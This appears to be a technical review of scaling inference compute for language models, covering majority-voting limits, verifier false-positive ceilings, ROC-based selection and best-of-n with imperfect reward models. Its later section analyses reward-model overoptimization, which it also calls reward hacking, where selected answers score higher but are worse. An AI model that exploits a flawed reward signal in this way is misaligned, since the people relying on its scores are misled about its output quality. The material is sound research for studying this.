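Chen and colleagues fit a curve to results with up to 100 votes, and it predicted the rest of their fact-checking data well. But they assumed the curve's shape, and Liu proves that accuracy at a finite set of vote counts can't determine the limit unless we assume something about the questions near 50%. If no questions lie within some distance of 50%, accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast. If questions are spread smoothly across 50%, the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/√N with N votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes.

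With three or more possible answers, even knowing the success rate on every question isn't enough to predict the effect of voting. Suppose the correct answer has a 40% probability. If all the errors fall on one wrong answer, that answer has 60% and the vote converges on it. If the errors divide equally between two wrong answers, each has 30% and the vote converges on the correct one. With three votes, accuracy is already 35.2% in the first case and 42.4% in the second. How much voting helps also depends on whether the model repeats one mistake or makes many different ones.

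### The limit for recent models

Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, estimated the limit for eleven open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. (Their "best-of" refers to majority voting, with no judge involved.) They collected at least 80 answers per question from each model they ran on a test, removed those that a program could not read, and checked whether the commonest answer was correct. The tests were the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, 500 problems from MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions written by experts. These are the results for four of the models, with single-sample accuracy first and the limit second:

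| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH (500 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% | 87.8% → 94.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 96.0% |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 74.7% → 80.0% | 67.0% → 70.7% | 94.7% → 95.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 95.4% → 96.0% |

The limit was above single-sample accuracy for every model on every test they report. Gains ranged from 4 to 23 points on AIME 2025, from 1 to 8 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.3 to 7 on MATH. The eventual decline that Chen and colleagues observed can happen, but it is apparently not usual for reasoning models on these tests. Accuracy may still have peaked slightly above the limit before reaching it. The gains on GPQA Diamond may be smaller partly because each question has only four options, so wrong answers are spread over fewer alternatives.

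GPT-OSS-20B and MetaStone-S1-32B start within half a point of each other on AIME 2025, but their majority-voting limits are 10 points apart. Predicting this gap would require looking at the distribution of each model's answers to each question.

Results for individual questions show how much the spread of wrong answers matters to majority voting. GPT-OSS-20B answered problem 13 of AIME 2025 correctly in only 17 of 85 attempts (20%), but the correct answer was still its most common one. Phi-4-reasoning was right 28% of the time on problem 22, but its most common answer was 60671. No AIME answer can be larger than 999, so even a simple format check would have rejected it. On problem 15, neither model was correct in any attempt and both converged on the same wrong answer, 147, so a second model's errors aren't necessarily independent of the first's.

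These limits are estimates. AIME has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. When two answers are nearly tied, the one that appears most often among about 85 samples may not be the model's most common answer. None of the eleven models is a frontier system.

### Stopping early

Most questions don't need many votes. With five votes, GPT-OSS-20B reached 85.4% on AIME 2025, more than half of the way from its single-sample accuracy to its limit of 90.0%. Giving every question the same number of votes is wasteful, because a question on which the model nearly always gives the same answer needs only a few, while one whose top answers are almost equally common may need hundreds.

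Komiyama and colleagues let the number of votes vary. After each answer, their algorithm makes a Bayesian estimate of the probability that the leading answer is truly the model's most common one, allowing for answers that have not yet appeared. It stops sampling when the evidence for the leading answer passes a chosen threshold, or after 100 answers. With GPT-OSS-20B on the MATH problems, the algorithm needed an average of three samples per question to match the accuracy of a fixed ten, and about ten to match a fixed 100. It saved a smaller share of tokens than of samples, because the questions on which it stops early tend to be easy ones with short answers.

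Majority voting still needs many samples when the two most common answers are almost equally likely. If their probabilities differ by Δ, the number of samples needed grows as 1/Δ², and the team cites a known lower bound showing that no method of identifying the most common answer can improve on this.

Adaptive stopping reduces the number of samples needed to find the model's most common answer, but it does not change which answer that is. The algorithm tests whether one answer is clearly the most common. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, the algorithm will usually stop after a few samples and return that answer with high confidence.

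### Changing which answer wins

The limit moves only if something changes which answer collects the most weight, such as filtering the candidates before the vote. Chen and colleagues tested this by having GPT-3.5 judge each candidate and counting only those it accepted. The vote then converges on the most common answer among the accepted candidates, which may differ from the most common answer overall. Accuracy can still reverse direction with the filter. On a set of high-school physics questions, it first fell and then rose, while accuracy without the filter rose and then fell.

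Score-weighted voting has a similar limit. Nguyen and colleagues show that if the scores for each answer are normally distributed, it converges on the answer with the largest product of probability and average score. It would therefore converge on the correct answer to question B only if the judge's average score for that answer were more than 1.5 times its average for the common wrong answer. On question C, it would have to be more than 40 times as high. A judge that scores correct answers only modestly higher than wrong ones can therefore change the result on close questions, but is unlikely to do so where the correct answer is rare.

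Another way to make the votes less alike is to mix models. Komiyama and colleagues choose a model at random for each sample, using fixed probabilities as weights. As the number of samples grows, the winner converges to the answer with the highest weighted average probability across the models. With a single sample, it is best to put all the weight on the most accurate model. With many, including a weaker model can help, provided that it makes different mistakes.

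A mixture of 70% GPT-OSS-20B and 30% Phi-4-reasoning had a majority-voting limit of 93.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 90.0% and 83.3% for the two models alone. The 3.3-point gain over GPT-OSS-20B came from one problem, number 30. GPT-OSS-20B answered it correctly 16% of the time but gave a wrong answer more often, while Phi-4-reasoning gave the correct answer 30% of the time, more often than any other. The mixture still failed on problem 15, where both models share the same error, and on another problem that each model answered correctly only about 3% of the time.

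Finding the best weights requires questions with known answers. A standard optimisation method (a mixed-integer linear program) can then compute the weights that maximise the number of correct answers in the limit. The 93.3% figure is favourable because the weights were chosen and tested on the same 30 problems. A fairer test chose weights on AIME 2024 and applied them to AIME 2025, for all 165 combinations of three models. The mixture did at least as well as its best member in 106 combinations (64.2%) and worse in the other 59. Mixing models thus offers modest gains, and someone without a good set of practice questions could easily lose accuracy.

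### Tasks without an answer to count

The convergence theorem assumes that a program can tell when two candidates give the same answer. This can fail even in mathematics. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 45% of its samples, writing it as 1/2 in 25% and as 0.5 in 20%, and gives one particular wrong answer in 30%. If the program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, the vote converges on the wrong one. Komiyama and colleagues acknowledge that their program sometimes misread answers, particularly on MATH, where correct answers can be fractions, complex numbers or vectors.

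Deciding which answers count as the same is much harder for computer programs, because two correct programs can have almost no code in common and a one-character difference can make a program wrong. If every program counts as a different answer, each gets one vote and the winner is picked at random. Running the programs on some sample inputs makes it possible to group those that produce the same outputs. The vote then converges on the most common behaviour on those inputs, which may still come from a common bug.

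In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on olympiad problems. They considered voting inapplicable to code, and for the programming problems they selected a candidate by its pass rate on tests or by asking the model to choose the best. On mathematics and physics problems, the graders required valid reasoning as well as a correct final answer. Yu and colleagues therefore took a vote on the final answer first, and then had the model choose the best solution among those that reached the winning answer. The second step was needed because a flawed derivation can reach the same answer as a sound one, and a vote on final answers counts both equally.

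Majority voting cannot choose among candidate proofs of a given statement by comparing their final answers, because they all end in the same conclusion. Choosing among them therefore requires a judge from the start.

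## Pass-or-fail checks and the ceiling set by false positives

Unlike majority voting, a verifier can pick out a correct answer that is rare among the candidates. However, most verifiers accept some wrong answers, and these false positives put a ceiling on accuracy that more samples can't raise. The ceiling is lowest on questions the model rarely gets right, where large sample budgets add most to coverage.

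### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. A verifier accepts correct answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the false-positive rate. A single candidate is both correct and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. Resampling discards everything the verifier rejects, so the returned answer is a random draw from the answers it accepts. The chance that this answer is correct is

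$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The sample budget N does not appear in this formula. More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of returning a correct answer within N samples:

$$\frac{pt}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right),\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f$$

The first factor is the ceiling, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N candidates. Take a question with p = 1% and a verifier that accepts every correct answer (t = 1) and 5% of wrong ones:

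| Samples | Coverage | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 63% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 16.8% |

With ten samples, this verifier does nearly as well as an oracle. With 100 samples, it almost certainly accepts an answer, but that answer is wrong five times out of six. An oracle would need 100 attempts on average to find a correct answer, while this verifier stops after an average of 17, usually before a correct answer has appeared. Iyengar proves that false positives lower accuracy by at most the number of samples times the false-positive rate (N × f), so a verifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would lose at most one percentage point over ten samples.

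The effect of p is easier to see in odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one. The verifier multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 20 here. If p is 10%, the model gives one correct answer for every nine wrong ones. Among accepted answers there are 20 correct ones for every nine wrong, which is 69%. If p is 1%, the odds go from 1 in 99 to 20 in 99, which is only 17%. The ceilings for some other values, all with t = 1, are:

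| p | f = 5% | f = 0.5% | f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 17% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 17% | 67% |

If the model is a tenth as likely to answer correctly, the verifier must produce about a tenth as many false positives to reach the same ceiling.

Verifiers also reject some correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of checks for mathematics benchmarks, which often recognise only some of the valid answers. Stroebl and colleagues consider this the lesser problem, because the model can keep sampling until the verifier accepts a correct answer. That is right if f is zero. Otherwise, halving t halves the odds that an accepted answer is correct. With f = 5% and p = 10%, lowering t from 100% to 50% reduces the ceiling from 69% to 53%. Wrongful rejections also lower accuracy when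 there are few other samples to choose from. Iyengar examined a coding agent that resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, with one attempt each. Filtering those attempts through a language model that assessed the code changes lowered the figure to 25.1%.

The false-positive rate, f, depends on which wrong answers the model tends to give, as well as on the verifier. On the invented question B, the model is right 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. If the verifier accepts that wrong answer and rejects all others, f is 64% and the ceiling is 40%. Running the same check again would not raise the ceiling, because it would give the same verdict.

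With 100 samples, a verifier with t = 1 and f = 5% would reach accuracies of 97%, 90%, 17% and 0% on the four invented questions A to D, an average of 51%. Coverage is 66%, and majority voting approaches 25%, so even a flawed verifier is much better than a vote here. The model never answers question D correctly. An oracle would reveal this failure by rejecting every candidate, but the flawed verifier accepts a wrong answer after 20 attempts on average.

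### Wrong programs that pass their tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, which served as the verifier. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more. They used at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

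In one exercise, the program must return only the positive numbers in a list. A small model called CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also converts each number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The original tests contain only integers, so the function passes them, but it fails the extended tests. Other false positives mishandled empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

The lower a model's single-sample accuracy, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear. The share that were correct is the ceiling on a model's accuracy, however many samples it draws. For many weaker models, this ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample. Exercises with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct.

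Iyengar reanalysed these data and found that the false-positive rate f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with a model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the result from Stroebl and colleagues, who report the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's wrong programs are probably nearly right, so a thin set of tests often misses the fault, but the model writes few wrong programs. If, for illustration, Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 90%, then with the measured false-positive rates and t = 1, 88% of Vicuna-7B's passing programs would be correct, compared with 97% of GPT-4o's.

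So a value of f measured on one model does not apply to the next. A test suite that rejected nearly every wrong program from an older model may pass a substantial share of the wrong programs from a newer one. Iyengar recommends remeasuring the verifier whenever the model changes.

Stroebl and colleagues presented their paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but all their models date from before 2025. The strongest was GPT-4o, and the others included GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1, Code Llama, Phi-3 and Cohere's Command models. None was a reasoning model. The exercises are also much simpler than the work people now give coding agents. The formula applies to any model, but we can't tell from these results how far a current small model's ceiling lies below a current frontier model's performance.

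The comparison with GPT-4o also depends on the tests. The extended tests defined correctness, so if the team had also used them as the verifier, every accepted program would have counted as correct, and only coverage would have limited the weaker models. The result therefore shows that weak models cannot make up for weak tests by sampling more, but not how well they would do with strong tests.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

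False positives flatten the accuracy curve but do not make it fall. Iyengar's formula shows that, on any single question, the chance of returning a correct answer never decreases as N grows. More attempts can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as it often is with software meant for deployment.

Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program that passed the tests a penalty from 0 to 8. They set no penalty for computation. At a penalty of 4, the best cap on attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to attempt the exercises. For some models, including the Code Llama and Command families, the best cap was much higher when the penalty was low, and the team found no intuitive reason for the difference.

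A simple model from the paper's appendix explains why the best cap is low. With values from Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval+, 58% of exercises are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. These values give the following chances that the process ends at each attempt, as a share of all exercises:

| Attempt | Ends with a correct program | Ends with a wrong program |
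|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

The first attempt settles most of the easy exercises, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where only 37% of accepted programs are correct. From the third attempt on, another try is more likely to add a wrong program than a correct one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best, and if it does ten times as much, it is best to make none.

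The right cap on attempts depends on how much harm an error would do, and Stroebl and colleagues do not claim to know this for any real use. Someone who reviews every program before using it might reasonably allow many more attempts than someone who deploys code automatically.

### Choosing how strict the check should be

A fixed set of unit tests has one true-positive rate and one false-positive rate for a given model and question. Many other judges give a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an answer passes. Raising the threshold rejects more wrong answers, but also more correct ones.

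A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting t against f for every possible threshold. The curve runs from t = 0, f = 0, where the judge accepts nothing, to t = 1, f = 1, where it accepts everything. Random scores give a straight diagonal between these points, because every threshold accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. An oracle's curve rises straight to t = 1 while f is still zero. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

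Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that p and the ROC curve are enough to determine accuracy on a question, both for best-of-n and for resampling until an answer passes the threshold, which they call rejection sampling. With rejection sampling, accuracy is simply the ceiling formula with the t and f of the chosen threshold. The average number of samples is

$$C=\frac{1}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

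so accuracy equals C·p·t. Stricter thresholds cost more samples because the judge accepts fewer answers.

Best-of-n fails when a wrong candidate gets the highest score. If t(f) is the height of the ROC curve at f, the accuracy of best-of-n is

$$1-(1-p)\,N\int_0^1\bigl[(1-p)(1-f)+p\,(1-t(f))\bigr]^{N-1}df$$

The bracket is the chance that a random candidate scores below the threshold for f. Raised to the power N − 1, it is the chance that all the other candidates score below a wrong candidate that scores exactly at the threshold. The integral averages this chance over the scores of wrong candidates.

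If the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it gets less steep from left to right, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. With an oracle and p = 30%, for example, rejection sampling needs 3.3 samples on average and always ends with a correct answer. Best-of-4 uses four samples every time, but in 24% of cases all four are wrong. Rejection sampling stops as soon as it succeeds, which leaves more samples for questions on which the first attempts fail. However, the developer controls the budget only indirectly, through the threshold, and the samples are harder to run in parallel.

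This advantage disappears as the budget grows, because the two methods have the same limit. If the ROC curve starts from zero with slope m, both approach

$$\frac{mp}{mp+1-p}$$

This is the earlier ceiling with m in place of t/f. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

Dorner and colleagues tested this with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on GSM8K and MATH500, a 500-question subset of MATH. Two larger Qwen models scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the team averaged five scores per answer. Rejection sampling, capped at 25 samples, beat best-of-n at small budgets, but best-of-n caught up at larger ones.

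### Small budgets do not predict large ones

With a small budget the threshold must be loose, so accuracy depends on the right end of the ROC curve, where the judge only has to reject obviously bad answers. With a large budget the threshold can be strict, and accuracy depends on the left end, where the judge must distinguish correct answers from the most convincing wrong ones. A judge may be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

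Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct, and two judges behave identically at loose thresholds. At the strictest threshold they share, both accept 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so rejection sampling with either judge takes 3.1 samples on average and is right 50% of the time. If the first judge gets stricter, it rejects the same proportion of the correct and wrong answers it had been accepting, so accuracy stays at 50% however large the budget. The second judge has a stricter threshold at which it accepts 50% of correct answers and only 1% of wrong ones, which raises accuracy to 93% at an average of 9.3 samples. Results from up to three samples per question would not distinguish the two judges.

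Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever accuracy someone has measured for rejection sampling up to a given budget, one judge consistent with those results would approach 100% accuracy as the budget grows, and another would fall to zero. If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy can't fall, but it could still either stop improving immediately or approach 100%. They prove a similar result for best-of-n. In the full GSM8K experiment, the two judges gave the same accuracy at small budgets but noticeably different accuracy at larger ones.

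This is a serious problem for anyone who extrapolates a curve of accuracy against samples, but the theorem assumes that they know nothing else about the judge. With a pass-or-fail test, a developer can check a few candidates by hand or with better tests, estimate p, t and f for each question, and calculate the ceiling. Iyengar tried this on MATH and CodeContests, with a simulated verifier and an initial 32 samples per question. At larger budgets, up to 8,192 samples, a power law fitted to the first results was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, because it kept rising after accuracy had levelled off. The formula with measured error rates was off by 1.9 points. The gap was much smaller with the real public tests of CodeContests, where the power law was off by 2.8 points and the formula by 2.1. Using coverage as the forecast was the worst approach, with errors of 6 to 24 points for real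 verifiers.

However, very low false-positive rates are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that f is below 0.1%, a developer must see the verifier reject about 3,000 wrong candidates without accepting any. Even a rate of 0.05% leaves a third of accepted answers wrong on a question with p = 0.1%, as the table of ceilings shows.

### Proof checkers and stronger tests

One way to avoid this ceiling is to use a verifier that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Proof checkers such as Lean come close to this because they check every step of a formal proof. Apart from bugs in the checker, f is zero, so accuracy can approach 100% on any question that the model has some chance of proving. If one attempt in a million succeeds, the system needs a million attempts on average, but the proof it finds is valid. Coverage is then a realistic measure of what sampling can achieve, unlike on most tasks.

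The formal statement may still fail to express the original problem. Suppose a problem concerns numbers that are below 3 or above 5, and the translator writes "and" instead of "or". No number satisfies both conditions, so any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will accept a proof of a theorem that has no content. Sampling more proofs doesn't help, because every proof of that statement has the same defect.

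The risk is greater if a model writes both the statement and the proof, because the ceiling formula applies again. Suppose 1% of translations contain an error that makes the theorem easy to prove. If half of the proof attempts succeed on those translations, and one in a thousand succeeds on the faithful ones, about five in six accepted proofs will prove the wrong statement. This share grows as the original problem gets harder.

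A person can remove much of this risk by checking the statement once, before any sampling. This usually takes far less work than checking proofs, and the system can then make any number of attempts. The wider obstacle is producing a formal statement in the first place. Wang and colleagues call translating ordinary mathematics into formal systems a significant challenge that limits the use of this approach. Many questions people ask a language model, such as how best to summarise a report, have no formal version.

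Programs are in between. Developers can keep adding tests, and the move from HumanEval to HumanEval+ shows that extra tests catch many wrong programs. Each tenfold cut in false positives makes the odds that an accepted program is correct ten times higher. But a check can reject most wrong programs and still be weak. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) compares verifiers of different strengths on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. The artificial ones among them reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. If these accept every correct program and the model is right 10% of the time, only 13%, 18% and 31% of the accepted programs, respectively, would be correct.

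Newer evidence on how often real tests accept wrong programs is mixed. Iyengar ran 80,403 CodeContests programs and found that the public tests rarely accept wrong ones. However, the programs came from older Llama and Gemma models, and here too stronger models had higher false-positive rates. Yang and colleagues used reasoning models and found that choosing the program that passed the most printed examples lost less than one percentage point to selection errors. Both studies used competition-style problems with exact specifications. Tests for changes to a large software project have to cover much more behaviour, so low false-positive rates on competition problems are weak evidence about how reliable those tests are.

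Benchmarks can also hide false positives. *Test-Time Self-Play* uses the combined public and private tests both as its strongest verifier and as its standard of correctness. By definition, that verifier never accepts a wrong program, even though a program it accepts might fail on other inputs. Stroebl and colleagues warn that they would have missed the errors they found if they had selected and graded programs with the same tests.

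### Checks on mathematical answers

Mathematics benchmarks usually check the final answer against an answer key. When the derivation matters too, every correct answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false positive.

More sampling does not remove these flaws. In human checks by Wang and colleagues, the gap between accuracy judged by the answer key and by people persisted at every sample budget they tried, with best-of-n, score-weighted voting and two kinds of tree search. In one flawed solution, a model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still reached the correct answer.

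Model size was a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. On AIME, with the best of 256 candidates, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reached a larger share of its correct answers through flawed solutions than the much smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which specialises in mathematics. The Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors more often. Current reasoning models may have very different rates of flawed solutions.

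Outside benchmarks there is usually no answer key, so a system often has to use a language model as the judge. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight such judges accepted on average 93% of the correct answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to MATH problems and 51% of the wrong ones. Passing a check with those rates less than doubles the odds that an answer is correct. If 10% of a model's answers are correct, the ceiling on accuracy after the check is about 17%.

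## Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

The candidate that wins a best-of-n selection may be unusually good, or the reward model may have overrated it. Drawing more candidates makes both more likely. Depending on the kind of error the reward model makes, true quality may keep rising as n grows, though more and more slowly, or it may eventually fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call the second outcome overoptimization or reward hacking.

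### When quality and error are both normal

Suppose the quality of a model's answers to a question is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.55.

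Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is real. If quality has variance σ_q² and error has variance σ_e², both with an average of zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

$$s\cdot\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

When quality and error have equal variances, each contributes half of the winning score. The chosen answer is therefore about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, and anyone who treats its score as a measure of its quality will overestimate it by a factor of two.

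| Candidates | Quality of the best candidate | Quality of the chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 |

Increasing the number of candidates a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000, raises the gain by about 0.95 standard deviations. Doubling the gain achieved with 100 candidates would take about two million candidates. An oracle's gains would slow in the same way, because exceptionally good answers are rare in a normal distribution. It would gain 1.34 standard deviations from the same hundredfold increase.

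A more accurate judge can replace a lot of sampling. If the standard deviation of its error falls from 1 to 0.5, the answer it chooses out of 100 has an expected quality of 2.24, almost as high as when the original judge chooses from 1,000.

### When large errors are more common than excellent answers

When the error is normally distributed, more candidates always help, because a higher score is always evidence of higher quality. This is not true of every error distribution. By Bayes' rule, the density of quality q given score s is proportional to φ(q)·f(s − q), where φ is the density of quality and f is the density of the error.

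If an answer of quality 2 and an answer of quality 0 both score 10, the first score has an error of 8 and the second an error of 10. If errors are standard normal, an error of 8 is about 66 million times as likely as an error of 10, so a score of 10 is strong evidence for quality 2 over quality 0.

Now suppose errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution resembles a normal distribution in the middle, but the chance of an error above z falls only as 1/z³ when z is large. An error of 8 is only 2.4 times as likely as an error of 10. For two answers with a score of 100, the corresponding errors are 98 and 100, and the ratio is 1.08. A score that high is almost no evidence of quality, because a huge error is by far the most likely explanation whether the answer is good or mediocre. The expected quality of the winner therefore returns to the average as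 N grows.

The following table gives the expected quality of the chosen answer for three reward models. The last two have the same error variance.

| Error distribution | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Heavy-tailed, variance 3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | below 0.1 |

With the heavy-tailed error, quality peaks at about 0.9 near N = 20. At ten candidates the two reward models with variance 3 are nearly impossible to tell apart, but at 10,000 quality is still rising with one and has lost most of its gain with the other. How a reward model behaves at large N depends on whether large errors are more common than excellent answers among the highest scores, so the average size of its errors is not enough to predict it.

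### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

Best-of-n changes the distribution of answers a user sees, and researchers usually measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives answer y with probability π(y) and best-of-n returns it with probability π_N(y), the KL divergence is the average of log(π_N(y)/π(y)) over the answers that best-of-n returns. It is zero if the two distributions are identical.

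A formula follows from ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single sample has a uniformly distributed rank u. The highest of N ranks has density N·u^(N−1), which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The average of its logarithm is

$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

This comes to 1.4 nats at N = 10, 3.6 at 100, 5.9 at 1,000 and 8.2 at 10,000. For large N, each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 2.3 nats. The ratio N·u^(N−1) is never more than N, so best-of-n can make any answer at most N times as likely as before. If the reward model badly overrates one answer in a million, best-of-100 will return such an answer at most once in 10,000 questions.

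Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. Suppose a model has just two possible outputs, each with a probability of 50%. At most, best-of-n can always return the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when each possible output is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the candidates, as with long texts.

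Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a single fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, judged by the same score that it maximises. This is because each of the N + 1 independent samples is equally likely to be the best. The limit is 91% at N = 10, 99% at 100 and 99.99% at 10,000. By this measure, almost all of the possible gain comes from the first hundred candidates, even with a perfect judge.

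### Measuring the rise and fall

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early sign of overoptimization in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a model to score solutions to grade-school math problems. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect systematically. Human ratings would have been too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then used best-of-n to choose answers by proxy score and recorded the gold reward of the chosen answers.

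The gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the curve that fitted was

$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where R is the gain in gold reward over a single sample, and α and β are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The team settled on this form using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. It falls slowly as N increases past the peak because KL grows only with the logarithm of N. If a curve peaked at 4 nats, for example, the best N would be about 150. About 22,000 candidates would still give three quarters of the maximum gain, and about 24 million would give none. The curve therefore implies that overshooting the best N by a factor of ten wastes a lot of computation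 but reduces quality only a little.

In the normal example, true quality grows roughly in proportion to d and never falls, so the example can account for the α term but not for the decline. As Gao and colleagues point out, the decline must come either from errors that are not normal or from something other than independent noise. A reward model might, for instance, systematically reward a feature that correlates with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

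Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the answers instead of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, selection raised the gold reward less, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. The gold reward still peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In this experiment, the point at which selection began to lower the gold reward therefore depended much more on the proxy than on the model that wrote the answers.

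These results come from GPT-3-era models, and the gold model used as the standard of truth was itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. It may miss some of the same errors they do, in which case the experiment would not detect errors that a person would notice. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes, the team also varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore can't use the fitted curve to estimate how much more data would make a larger N safe.

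### A limit for every selection rule

Overoptimization might be a flaw in best-of-n that a better selection rule could avoid. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how much of it comes from the reward model and how much from best-of-n itself.

They consider one question at a time. The base model gives answer y with probability π(y). Each answer has a true reward r*(y), between 0 and some maximum, which the rule cannot see, and a score r̂(y) from the reward model, which it can. The rule draws N answers and looks at their scores and probabilities. The error of the reward model is its mean squared error over the base model's answers:

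$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\right]$$

A rule's regret is how far its average true reward falls below that of a better distribution of answers, π*, called the comparator. For example, the comparator could be the base model's answers with the wrong ones removed.

The coverage coefficient measures how hard it is to reach the comparator from the base model:

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right]$$

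C is the average, over the comparator's answers, of the comparator's probability of giving an answer divided by the base model's. Suppose the comparator is the base model with its wrong answers removed. If the base model is right with probability p, every correct answer becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p. On the invented questions A to C, with success rates of 60%, 30% and 1%, C is 1.7, 3.3 and 100. On question D, which the model never answers correctly, no such comparator exists.

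The coverage coefficient differs from coverage in the sense of pass@k. It doesn't depend on the number of samples, and lower values are better, with a minimum of 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a combination of true reward and reward model on which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

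This bound does not depend on N, so drawing more samples cannot lower it. On question C, with C = 100 and a typical error ε of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.125. Halving ε halves the bound, and making correct answers four times as rare doubles it.

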